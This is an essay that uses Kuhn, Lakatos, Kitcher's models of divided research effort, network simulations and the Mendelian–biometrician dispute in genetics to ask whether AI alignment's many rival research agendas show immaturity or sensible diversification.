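# What the number of competing research agendas says about a field's maturity: AI alignment compared with genetics, macroeconomics, nutrition science and particle physics

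## What a paradigm is, and why a count of rival agendas is ambiguous

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers work on dozens of research agendas. An agenda is a line of work with its own aims, methods and reasons for expecting success, and it usually spans several papers and groups. Besides using different techniques, one group may regard another's central problem as a side issue, or doubt that the other's results would help even if they were correct.

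Some observers take this variety as a sign that the field has yet to agree on its foundations. Others see diversification, meaning that researchers divide their effort among several approaches to a shared problem because nobody knows which will succeed. The number of agendas is consistent with both readings. Both can be tested against older fields, since genetics, macroeconomics, nutrition science and particle physics have all had periods of open rivalry, with very different outcomes. Much of the vocabulary for this comparison comes from a dispute among philosophers of science in the 1960s.

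### Kuhn's stages and the case of electricity

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm is an achievement that a research community accepts as its model for choosing problems and judging solutions. It must be striking enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from competing approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was such a paradigm for the study of light in the eighteenth century. Kuhn called the research that follows such an achievement "normal science". Its practitioners share their problems and standards of solution, and no longer need to defend the foundations each time they publish.

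Before Newton, students of light belonged to competing schools. One held that light consisted of particles coming off bodies, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third that the medium interacted with something the eye sent out. Each school emphasised the observations it could explain best. Because no writer could assume agreement on the basics, each rebuilt the subject from the start, and wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. Kuhn did not regard these people as bad scientists, but he judged the net result of their work to be "something less than science". People now usually call a field in this condition pre-paradigmatic, and some alignment researchers describe their own field that way.

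Kuhn's fullest example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views about its nature as there were important experimenters. They disagreed even though most of them read one another's work. One group took attraction and the generation of charge by friction as basic, and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Neither group could make much sense of conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through some materials, but they had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

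Several investigators tried to bottle electricity because they believed it was a fluid. Their attempts led to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge, which at least two investigators developed independently in the early 1740s. Someone exploring electricity at random might never have built one. Benjamin Franklin worked on the jar almost from the start of his electrical research, and his success in explaining it was the most effective argument for his version of the fluid theory. His theory still could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Kuhn pointed out that a paradigm has to seem better than its competitors, but never explains all the facts.

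Sometime between 1740 and 1780, the researchers who called themselves "electricians" stopped arguing over first principles and began to study selected phenomena in detail, with equipment they designed for the purpose. After Franklin, they developed far more sensitive charge detectors, the first reliable techniques for measuring charge and a quantitative account of electrostatic force. They increasingly published their results in articles for other electricians rather than in books for the learned public. Most of the older schools faded as their members converted or died, and the profession ignored those who held out.

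Electricians still had rival theories, however. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed two fluids in place of Franklin's one, and electricians remained divided for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both camps kept using everything that Franklin's theory had given them. Similarly, chemists in the early nineteenth century shared the rules of chemical proportion that John Dalton's atomic theory had brought into general use, while they argued, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Convergence, in which rival groups come to accept the same results, methods or theory, can therefore stop partway. Someone counting only theories would have found rivals in both fields and missed how much their members shared.

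### Many paradigms, or none

The philosopher and linguist Margaret Masterman objected in *The Nature of a Paradigm* (in Lakatos and Musgrave, eds., *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, 1970) that Kuhn had failed to distinguish quite different situations. In what she called non-paradigm science, people collect whatever facts are at hand, every fact seems equally relevant, and the result is hard to tell from philosophy. In multiple-paradigm science, each group has a technique that solves puzzles and may become quite advanced, but the technique covers only part of the subject people set out to understand, and the groups' working definitions conflict. Argument over fundamentals therefore continues, and progress stays local. Masterman placed the psychology, social science and information science of her day in this category. She used a separate term, dual-paradigm science, for the contest between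 two paradigms just before a scientific revolution, when the disagreement is smaller and better defined.

A field with thirty groups could thus have no paradigm or thirty. If it has thirty, each group's results may be sound on their own terms, and the field lacks only a deeper idea to connect them. The difference is hard to see at the time. Masterman accepted the criticism that she could not tell a single new line of research from a whole new science, and therefore could not tell multiple-paradigm science from a mature field. Researchers can distinguish the two only in hindsight, once several lines of research have converged and clarified one another. Masterman also worried about researchers who follow a fashion and imitate one another before anyone has examined whether the shared technique suits the problem. She thought this especially common where computers could make work look more rigorous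 than it was. The number of agendas, whether small or large, therefore does not prove whether a field is mature.

Lakatos, a philosopher of science and mathematics, went further and denied that rivalry needs to end. His contribution to the same volume took the research programme as the basic unit of science. A research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its adherents have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when observations go against them. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation formed such a core. When the observations of John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, conflicted with Newton's theory of the moon, Newton kept the theory and taught Flamsteed a better account of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed corrected his data. Lakatos considered such adjustments legitimate as long as they led to new predictions and some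 of those predictions came true. He called a programme degenerating when its adherents only adjust it after the fact to fit observations.

For Lakatos, normal science is a research programme that has achieved a monopoly, which happens rarely and never for long. He wrote that the history of science "has been and should be a history of competing research ...". He thought scientists should protect a young programme for a while from a powerful established rival, and that they have good reason to drop an old one only when a competitor explains its successes and also predicts more. He considered a science mature if it consists of programmes whose adherents can say in advance what they will work on next and why, however many schools it has. He considered a patchwork of trial and error immature, even when some of the trials succeed.

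One consequence is that an experiment can take decades to settle a dispute between rival programmes, even when both sides accept the test in principle. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the earth moves through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that bodies change their dimensions as they move through it. Physicists came to see the experiment as decisive only some twenty-five years later, after Einstein's rival programme had explained the result and predicted much else. Lakatos may have overstated the importance of cases like this, since he also granted that experiments routinely decide between successive versions of a single programme.

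Kuhn later revised his terminology. In a 1969 postscript, he wrote that every scientific community has paradigms, including the competing schools of a field's early period. When a field matures, he argued, its community acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures the able researcher of success. In a reply to critics in the 1970 volume, he gave up the phrase "pre-paradigm period" but insisted on his original description of how fields mature, in which competing schools come first, then usually a notable achievement, after which most or all of the schools vanish.

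The same reply lists four conditions under which a field first becomes mature. Its practitioners must be able to make concrete predictions about some range of phenomena, and those predictions must succeed consistently for some interesting part of that range. A theory must justify the prediction techniques, explain why their success is limited and suggest how to improve them. Improving them must also be difficult enough to demand real talent. None of these conditions concerns the number of schools. Kuhn also rejected the idea, which he attributed to some social scientists, that a field could raise its status by first legislating agreement on fundamentals and then turning to puzzles. A funder who pushed everyone onto one agenda would lower the count without making the field more mature.

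Kuhn himself offered a version of the rival reading. He argued that when careful judgement may still be wrong, it can be vital for individual scientists to decide differently, because this is how the group spreads its risk. The case for deliberately dividing effort starts from the same idea.

### Measuring agreement from citations

An outsider who asks experts how far their field agrees is asking members of the rival camps. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to get around this problem in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). They treated the literature on a scientific proposition as a network of papers linked by citations, and looked for communities, which are clusters of papers more densely linked to one another than to the rest. They then examined how much those divisions mattered to the structure of the whole network over time. They drew on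 the sociologist Bruno Latour's image of the black box: once scientists accept a claim, they use it without re-examining it, so the divisions between camps should fade from the citations.

Shwed and Bearman first examined six propositions that now count as facts, among them that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not, according to the project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. As consensus formed, internal divisions became less important to the network. They then applied the method to two propositions then in dispute, about mobile phones and cancer and about the MMR vaccine and autism. Their later article, *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), describes three paths a literature can take. Climate research followed a spiral, in which recent answers quickly raised new questions in new areas. Smoking research in the 1950s went in circles around old questions. Research on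 autism and vaccines stayed flat, with scientists answering outside criticism that Shwed and Bearman considered irrelevant.

That second article was a reply to Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, who had argued that the procedure has little value unless it separates approving citations from critical ones. Shwed and Bearman answered that their critics had misunderstood the role of communities in the method, and that sorting citations by attitude would bring back the expert judgement they had set out to avoid. The reply is fair, but the objection still has some force for fields like optics before Newton, where authors wrote largely against other schools. If modern researchers did the same, their hostile citations would link the camps in the citation network and make the field look more united than it was.

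The arithmetic contains a further difficulty. A common index of division in a network is modularity, the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share one would expect if the links were random. For k communities with equal numbers of links, it comes to

Q = s − 1/k

where s is the share of links inside communities. Two schools that never cite each other score 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Ten groups that each keep 60 per cent of their links inside the group score 0.6 − 1/10, which is also 0.5. The first field has split in two, while the second has a good deal of traffic between many specialties.

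*Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, a study of HIV/AIDS research in two journals from 1988 to 2008, warns about this mixing of the number of communities with their separation. Modularity rose over the two decades even though the field advanced rapidly, so growing separation may simply mean specialisation. Modularity also dropped sharply in both journals after they introduced discipline-like labels for articles, and such labels can change who reads and cites whom without changing what anyone believes.

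McFarland and co-authors used the wording of articles to measure consensus in eight disciplines, and scored it separately from the speed of discovery. They found consistent differences between the natural and social sciences, with some departures from the expected ranking within each. Separate scores seem right, because researchers in a field can agree with each other while discovering little.

### Four questions for any divided field

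A field may have many rival agendas because it lacks foundations or because its researchers are sensibly diversifying. Neither the number of agendas nor a single index of division is enough to tell which. But we would expect rival groups to behave differently in each case, and four questions help identify the differences.

1. Do the rivals share a problem? Diversification requires it, since groups that pursue different goals are not betting on the same outcome. If foundations are missing, each group will tend to define the field's task in terms of its own technique.

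2. Do they accept a shared test, meaning an observation or experiment whose result rival groups accept, in practice, as counting for or against them? Statements of principle are weak evidence here. It is more informative to see whether anyone changes course after a bad result.

3. Does work accumulate across groups? Supporters of one electrical fluid and of two built on the same body of results. In a field without foundations, researchers keep starting again, and an agenda that fails leaves little for the others to use.

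4. Do groups outlive their leaders? A personal school is a group whose members share loyalty to a leading figure and to that figure's concepts, and a field that consists of such groups is guru-driven. The Abbé Nollet was the most influential electrician on the European continent in the middle of the eighteenth century. Franklin recalled that Nollet "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil.

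## When a field gains by pursuing several approaches at once

Kuhn observed that a group of scientists spreads its risk when its members judge differently, but he did not work out how much disagreement a group needs. *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), treats this as a problem of how to divide researchers among theories. It starts with chemistry in the 1780s, when the theory that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston was losing ground to Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Suppose that one morning the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reverses the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all study phlogiston in the morning and all switch to Lavoisier's theory that afternoon. Each chemist has behaved reasonably, but anyone planning the research would want some chemists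 working on each theory when the evidence is so close.

Kitcher thought the problem remains even if chemists can work on a theory they don't believe. Chemists who want true beliefs, and who ignore what their colleagues are doing, have no reason to spend years on the theory that is probably false. They have a reason only once they notice that plenty of people are already working on the better theory. His historical example was continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Geologists later accepted that continents move. Kitcher thought the field was better off with this minority, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable on the evidence of the time.

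### Ten researchers and two methods

Kitcher described each method by a return function, which gives the chance that the method succeeds when n people work on it. A simple version is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how much each additional person helps.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Ten researchers can choose between methods A and B. At most one method is right: A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.1. If a method is right, n people working on it succeed with probability 1 − 0.5^n, so one person has an even chance and each additional person halves the remaining chance of failure. If all ten choose A, the field succeeds with probability

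0.6 × (1 − 0.5^10) = 0.599

If six choose A and four choose B, the probability is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5^6) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^4) = 0.872

An even split gives the same result. The gain is large because the tenth person on A raises the field's chance of success by less than 0.001, while the first person on B raises it by 0.15.

Now suppose adding people raises the chance of success more slowly. If we replace 0.5 with 0.9, one person working on the right method has a one-in-ten chance of success, and even ten people will often fail.

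| Researchers on A and B | Chance of success, fast returns (0.5) | Chance of success, slow returns (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.599 | 0.391 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.823 | 0.399 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.858 | 0.394 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.872 | 0.384 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.872 | 0.369 |

With slow returns, the best split is eight to two, but it is barely better than putting everyone on A. An even split is worse than either.

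Kitcher derived the best number of people on A for this kind of return function:

n = (kN + ln p_A − ln p_B) / 2k

Here N is the total number of researchers, and p_A and p_B are the prospects of the two methods. The formula gives 5.5 people on A with fast returns and 8.3 with slow ones, in line with the table. Dividing the workforce is better than putting everyone on A when ln p_A − ln p_B is smaller than kN. A larger field, a larger contribution from each researcher and more similar prospects all favour dividing, and more of one can make up for less of another. With slow returns, a field of seven or fewer researchers should put everyone on A.

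Some methods yield almost nothing until enough people work on them, then improve quickly and finally level off. Kitcher found that a field should divide its effort between two such methods if it has enough people to bring both to their full potential. If it has no more people than one method needs, they should all work on the more promising one. A small field that divided its effort among dozens of such methods would get little from any of them, even if each looked sensible on its own.

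### How competition for credit spreads people out

Scientists mostly choose their own problems, so a good division of labour has to arise without a planner. Kitcher asked whether self-interest could produce one. Suppose that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to win it. Crowding then makes a method less attractive. In the fast version of the example, a researcher who works on A with nine others has a 0.06 chance of the prize, while one who moves alone to B has a 0.15 chance. Researchers keep moving until seven are on A and three are on B, when nobody gains by switching. The field's chance of success is then 0.858, close to the best possible, although nobody was trying to help the field.

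The match is imperfect because a researcher's chance of winning the prize differs from how much that researcher adds to the field's chance of success. The seventh researcher on A has a 0.085 chance of winning but raises the field's chance of success by only 0.005. On B, the same researcher would have a 0.070 chance of winning and would raise the field's chance by 0.019. With slow returns, competition produces no variety, because the first person to leave A would reduce their own chance of winning from 0.039 to 0.030. Kitcher noticed a similar problem with methods that need a critical mass of researchers, where a person who switches alone achieves nothing. A laboratory director may be able to solve this by moving a whole group at once, and Kitcher concluded that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a scientific community more flexible.

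In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2003) applied this kind of reasoning to the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if competitors were very close. He explained the rule as a way to allocate effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Researchers who expect no reward for finishing second have a reason to avoid the most crowded approach. The rule suits problems where a second success adds little to the first, because society then loses little by leaving the second unrewarded.

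For competition to work this way, scientists need to know roughly how promising each method is and how many people are already using it. Kitcher admitted that exact probabilities are an idealisation, but thought that researchers often have a rough sense of whether too few or too many of their colleagues are using a method.

### How limited communication keeps alternatives alive

In Kitcher's account, some people work on a method they consider inferior because they hope for a larger share of the credit. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes a way to preserve variety even when everyone works on the method they think is best.

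Zollman imagined four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old, well-understood one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who favour it try it. The new treatment really is better, but both experiments happen to point slightly the other way, which has a probability of 0.16 in his example. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate drops to 0.46. Everyone then uses the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake. If the optimist had known only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56. She would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the error.

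Zollman then simulated larger groups. Each simulated scientist tries the treatment that currently seems better, then updates by the rules of probability on the result and on the results of linked colleagues. Scientists arranged in a ring, who saw only their own results and those of their two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than scientists who saw everyone's results, but took much longer to reach their conclusions. Across every possible network of three to six people, groups with more links similarly tended to learn faster but make more mistakes. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only a few people, so someone is usually still testing the better treatment when more accurate results arrive.

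Zollman added in 2010 that strong initial opinions can have the same effect, since people who hold them do not give up a theory after one bad result. But strong opinions combined with sparse communication can keep a group divided indefinitely. Groups benefit from transient diversity, meaning variety that lasts long enough to give each option a fair trial and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends this idea to cooperative teams in general, where inertia and noisy communication can also delay agreement. If a field has many agendas because its members are diversifying well, some of those agendas should eventually end.

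In particle physics, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, ATLAS and CMS, have nearly identical goals and about 3,000 collaborators each. *Social dilemmas in science*, by Lucas Gautheron, describes how the two teams develop separate instruments and strategies and restrict communication with each other at certain times. The duplication is expensive, but it raises the chance that at least one design works and lets each team check the other's discoveries.

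It is less clear how often the benefit occurs. Zollman had given the two treatments almost equal success rates, 0.5 and 0.501. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with a wider range of values. In groups of ten, with 1,000 trials per person in each round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment's success rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525. Larger groups were also less likely to be misled by unlucky results. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was always right but took 1,977.

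Sparse communication therefore helps mainly when a group is small, collects little data at a time and is comparing options that are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out that it seems odd to ask people to ignore good data in those conditions. To preserve variety without hiding results, they preferred that scientists share everything while some keep testing the less popular theory, or that the field demand more evidence before it drops a theory. They also found that the need for transient diversity held up across all the models they discussed, which makes it a safer conclusion than the advice to communicate less.

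### Explorers and followers

Rewarding whoever finishes first suits research with a single goal, such as the search for the structure of DNA. But Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that in most research, groups work on the same broad topic with slightly different aims, and one group's discovery gives the others something to build on. They represented such a topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stands for one approach, a particular combination of questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Its height represents how significant the findings from that approach would be. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills.

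Simulated scientists moved around this landscape under one of three rules. "Controls" ignored everyone else and tried to climb. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, after an average of 6,075 steps. Ten mavericks found both in 99 per cent of runs, after an average of 80 steps, and ten followers never did. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of significant approaches that the group explored from 17 to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the mavericks had stimulated the followers, although ten mavericks working alone explored 12 per cent in the same number of steps. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks.

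Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the program behind these results and found errors in two of the three rules. Controls should keep walking on flat ground, according to the published description, but in the program they stood still there 98 per cent of the time. Alexander and colleagues also tried even simpler rules for comparison. Ten scientists who walked in straight lines found both peaks in more than 99 per cent of runs, after 1,855 steps on average. Ten who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, succeeded in about 99 per cent of runs and took 249 steps.

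The controls were therefore a poor standard of comparison, and Alexander and colleagues also showed that uniform groups can do better than mixed ones. They accepted that scientists gain by dividing their labour, since it avoids repetition and uses different talents, but argued that this landscape gave no further reason to mix research styles. On more rugged landscapes, they found that learning from others helped only in particular circumstances.

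Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected that Weisberg and Muldoon's model implies it would be best if every scientist were a maverick, and attributed this result to implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's revised landscape, a mixture of explorers and followers did have an advantage, though not under all conditions. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, also extended the landscape approach and found that diversity and learning from others help only when the problem is difficult enough.

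Rosenstock and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about networks, but a problem can be difficult in more than one way. A field has reason to keep pursuing several approaches when early evidence is likely to mislead, as with Zollman's two treatments, but it may do better to concentrate on fewer when each additional researcher achieves little, as in the slow version of the worked example. The landscape models also describe a mixture of research habits, not a number of agendas. A hundred mavericks could produce a hundred agendas while agreeing completely about which discoveries would be valuable.

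### The need to recognise success

All these models assume that researchers can recognise success. Kitcher stipulated that any answer a method delivers is recognisably correct or incorrect. Zollman's scientists may be unlucky in their results, but they never disagree about whether a given trial succeeded. In the landscape model, visiting a square always reveals the true significance of that approach. Weisberg and Muldoon also required scientists on the same topic to make nearly the same judgements of significance. That assumption may not hold for AI safety experts, who often disagree about the merits of research proposals.

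The assumption also matters for credit, because a priority rule can reward the first success only if the community can identify it. Vale and Hyman (2016), in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, distinguished disclosing a discovery from having the community validate it, and noted that validation often takes longest for the most novel work. Someone who leaves a crowded method for an unusual one may therefore wait longer for credit, which weakens the incentive to leave.

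When Kitcher moved from methods to theories, he assumed that any theory that overcomes all its known problems is true. He called this "very optimistic" and conceded in a footnote that ingenious people might keep a false theory looking plausible. His preliminary work on a more complicated model suggested that the simpler one would often be roughly right. But the worked example shows that much can depend on the assumption.

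Suppose that, in the fast version with five researchers on each method, a wrong method produces a convincing false answer as readily as a right method produces a true one, and nobody can tell the two apart. The field will usually end up with two incompatible answers. Its best policy is then to accept A's answer, because A was more likely to be right from the start, and to use B's only if A produces none. The field's chance of accepting the truth is 0.590, slightly less than the 0.599 it would have with everyone on A. Nearly all the work on B is wasted, even though B is the right method three times in ten. With a test that exposed half of the false answers, the same split would give a chance of 0.731. A perfect test would restore the full 0.872.

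## Genetics, 1900 to 1918: two hostile schools that merged

In the early twentieth century, two British schools of heredity disagreed about what a successful theory would look like. The Mendelians, led by William Bateson, bred plants and animals and counted the offspring of each kind. The biometricians, led by Karl Pearson and Raphael Weldon, measured how closely relatives resembled each other in large populations. The statistician Udny Yule argued in 1902 that the two approaches were compatible, and in 1918 Ronald Fisher published a theory that accounted for both kinds of evidence.

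### Crosses and correlations

Bateson and Weldon met as students at Cambridge in 1879 and became friends. Both wanted to know how new species arise. Weldon came to believe, as Darwin had, that natural selection gradually accumulates small differences, while Bateson thought that new forms could appear in jumps. *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* (Davis, 2022) describes how their friendly teasing turned into hostility. In 1894 Bateson published a book on discontinuous variation, and Weldon, reviewing it in *Nature*, complained that the reasoning was less careful than the collection of facts. A year later they were arguing in the same journal about the ancestry of a garden flower, and their private letters had turned to accusations of dishonesty. They had been quarreling for several years before they began to argue about Mendel's work.

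Weldon and his wife Florence measured large numbers of wild crabs and shrimps, and Pearson developed statistical methods to analyse the data. They built on the work of Francis Galton, who had studied height in families. Galton estimated that if two parents average 9 centimetres above the population mean, their children will average about 6 centimetres above it (Bernardo, 2020, *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding*). Pearson later found an average correlation of 0.51 between the heights of parents and children, and 0.53 between brothers, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

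The biometricians summarised such findings in a law of ancestral heredity, which predicts a trait from measurements of parents, grandparents and more distant ancestors. The law does not explain how traits are inherited. Pearson did not see this as a defect because he believed that science describes phenomena rather than explaining them.

Bateson wanted a mechanism, and in 1900 he found one in Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on peas, which three botanists on the Continent had just drawn attention to. In modern terms, Mendel proposed that each plant has two copies of a factor and passes one at random to each offspring. A pea with one "yellow" copy and one "green" copy looks yellow, because yellow is dominant and green recessive. When two such peas breed, a quarter of their offspring receive two green copies, so yellow peas outnumber green ones by three to one. Bateson's collaborators, including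 Edith Saunders and Charles Hurst, reported similar patterns in garden stocks and rabbits.

Weldon objected that pea colour often varies continuously between green and yellow, and he suspected that Mendel's neat categories resulted from inbreeding before the crosses. He also had a student, Arthur Darbishire, test Mendel's theory by crossing Japanese waltzing mice with albino mice.

### The meeting of August 1904

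The dispute peaked at the 1904 meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Cambridge. Bateson, president of the zoological section, used his address on 18 August to defend Mendelism. According to the philosopher Yafeng Shan's *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry*, he called the statistical approach "a misleading instrument". The next morning Saunders and Hurst presented results that supported Mendel, and Darbishire admitted that some of his mice seemed to support Mendel too. Weldon replied that, until biologists had better experiments, they should prefer the plain descriptions of Galton and Pearson to a mechanism that nobody could demonstrate. Bateson answered that only Mendel's hypothesis could connect many facts that had previously seemed incoherent.

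Pearson then proposed a three-year truce, arguing that investigation rather than debate would settle the matter. By his own later account, Bateson refused and held up volumes of *Biometrika*, the biometricians' journal, as proof of their folly.

Much of what people repeat about the meeting comes from participants. Reginald Punnett, another of Bateson's collaborators, remembered a complete victory for Bateson, and Shan repeats a suggestion that historians in the 1970s relied heavily on Punnett's memoir. In one popular version, the exasperated chairman announces "Let them fight it out!", but according to the report in *Nature*, he closed the session by saying that the debate had been of much value.

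Both sides could have accepted Pearson's proposal without conceding anything. He did not say which observations would count against either theory. But that same year he published a calculation that looked like a shared test.

### Why Pearson expected one third

Pearson asked how closely parents and children should resemble each other if Mendel was right. Consider one factor with two equally common versions, T and t, in a population that mates at random. A quarter of people are TT, half are Tt and a quarter are tt. If T is completely dominant, TT and Tt look the same. Give them a score of 1, and give tt a score of 0. The variance of the score, which is its average squared distance from the mean, is

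1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16

A parent is tt with probability 1/4 and always passes on t. The other parent passes on t half the time, so parent and child are both tt with probability 1/8. For two unrelated people the probability would be 1/16. The difference between these, 1/16, is the covariance, which measures how far parent and child vary together. Dividing it by the variance gives the correlation:

(1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3

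If many such factors add up to produce a trait, the covariance and the variance grow in proportion, so the correlation stays at 1/3. Mendel's theory therefore seemed to predict the same correlation for every trait in every species. Pearson found that the observed correlations were nearer 0.45 to 0.5 and differed somewhat between traits and species (Hill 2018, *Contributions to quantitative genetic models by Yule and by Weinberg*). He concluded that Mendel's laws could not be the basis of inheritance for traits like height.

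Yule, who had once worked as Pearson's demonstrator, pointed out in 1906 that the figure of 1/3 depends on complete dominance, which is not an essential part of Mendel's theory. If Tt is instead exactly halfway between the other two types, the score is the number of T copies. Each copy contributes a variance of 1/4, for a total of 1/2. Parent and child share one copy by descent, which gives a covariance of 1/4. The correlation is then 1/2, close to what Pearson had observed.

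Dominance can also be partial. Let h be 0 if Tt is exactly halfway and 1 if it looks the same as TT. With equally common versions, the correlation between parent and child is

1 / (2 + h²)

With half dominance (h = 0.5), the parent-child correlation is 0.44. Yule added that the environment would also lower the correlation. If there is no dominance but the environment causes one ninth of the variance, the correlation is also 0.44. He concluded that parent-child correlations could not distinguish these two explanations, and that Mendel's theory was much more flexible than Pearson had made it appear.

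Yule answered Pearson, but his argument also made the theory harder to refute, because Mendelians could now explain any correlation up to 1/2 by choosing a suitable amount of dominance or environmental influence. They still needed an independent way to distinguish the effects of dominance from those of environment.

### How Fisher divided the variance

Mendelians also had to explain why height varies continuously when Mendel's factors are separate units. According to Bernardo, they even took the lack of distinct classes as a sign that such traits were not heritable. The explanation is that many factors can affect one trait. One factor without dominance gives three classes in the proportions 1:2:1. Three equal factors give seven, in the proportions 1:6:15:20:15:6:1. Ten give twenty-one, and only about one person in a million belongs to the tallest. If the standard deviation of height is 7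 centimetres, neighbouring classes with ten factors are about 3 centimetres apart, and modest differences in diet or health would blur them together. Moran and Smith (1966), in *Commentary on R.A. Fisher's Paper on the Correlation between Relatives*, note that this follows from the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent effects approaches a bell curve.

Fisher's *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918) combined this idea with a general theory of resemblance. Fisher allowed factors to differ in size, in dominance and in how common their versions were. He also introduced the term "variance", and used this quantity because the variances due to independent causes add up.

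Fisher divided the variance due to each factor into two parts. He fitted a straight line to the scores of the three types against their number of copies of T. The variance along this line is the additive variance, V_A, and the variance of the deviations from it is the dominance variance, V_D. In Pearson's case the scores are 0, 1 and 1, and the best line gives 1/4, 3/4 and 5/4. V_A is 1/8 and V_D is 1/16, which add up to the total of 3/16.

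A parent gives a child one copy of each factor, never a pair, so the covariance between parent and child is half the additive variance:

½V_A = 1/16

Siblings can receive the same copy from their mother and also the same copy from their father. This happens for a quarter of factors on average, so siblings share a quarter of the dominance variance as well:

½V_A + ¼V_D = 5/64

Dividing by 3/16 gives a correlation between siblings of 5/12, or 0.42. Dominance therefore lowers the resemblance between siblings less than that between parents and children. Environmental effects that each person experiences separately lower both equally. This difference allowed Fisher to distinguish the explanations that Yule could not.

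| Assumption | Parent and child | Siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dominance | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Half dominance | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| No dominance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No dominance, one ninth of variance environmental | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The two rows with a parent–child correlation of 0.44 differ only in the sibling correlation. In Pearson's data on height, the correlation was 0.507 for parents and children and 0.543 for siblings. Fisher thought both were above 0.5 because tall people tend to marry each other, and the correlation between husbands and wives was 0.28. After allowing for this, he thought it very unlikely that non-heritable causes contributed as much as 5 per cent of the variance in height.

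That estimate is the weaker part of the paper. Fisher acknowledged large sampling errors, and growing up together can also make siblings more alike, which would be counted as dominance under his method. The German physician Wilhelm Weinberg had already drawn attention to relatives' shared environments in 1910, as Hill notes. But the reconciliation does not depend on the exact estimate. Fisher had shown that Mendelian factors could produce the correlations that biometricians observed, and he derived their main result, the law of ancestral heredity, from the Mendelian theory they had opposed.

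### Sixteen years between suggestion and theory

Yule did not have Fisher's theory in 1902, so the delay was shorter than it looks. He had found that when the descendants of a cross interbreed at random, the three-to-one ratio remains stable. According to *The History of the Panmictic Population Concept and Its Legacy*, he concluded that Mendel's laws lead to a special case of ancestral heredity, which showed that the two sets of laws did not contradict each other. His work did not explain continuous traits, and he expected that a full theory was still to come.

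Experimental evidence that many factors could act on one trait also came later. In 1909 the Swedish plant breeder Herman Nilsson-Ehle reported crosses between red and white wheat in which only about one in 64 of the second generation was white. Three independent factors that can each make the grain red would produce this proportion, because a white grain must be recessive for all three, which has probability (1/4)³. In the United States, Edward East found similar evidence in maize at about the same time. Before these experiments, a biometrician could reasonably have regarded the idea of many factors as a convenient guess.

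By 1909 Pearson had also given up his original objection, and Fisher records that he came to approve of Yule's explanation. But Pearson did not become a Mendelian. In *Note on the Skin-Colour of the Crosses Between Negro and White*, published a few years after Weldon's death, he praised Mendel for drawing attention to segregation, the separation of a parent's two copies of a gene in the next generation, but denied that it was universal. The rivals therefore shared a test only in a limited sense, since Pearson changed his mind about what the correlations proved but kept his doubts about the wider theory.

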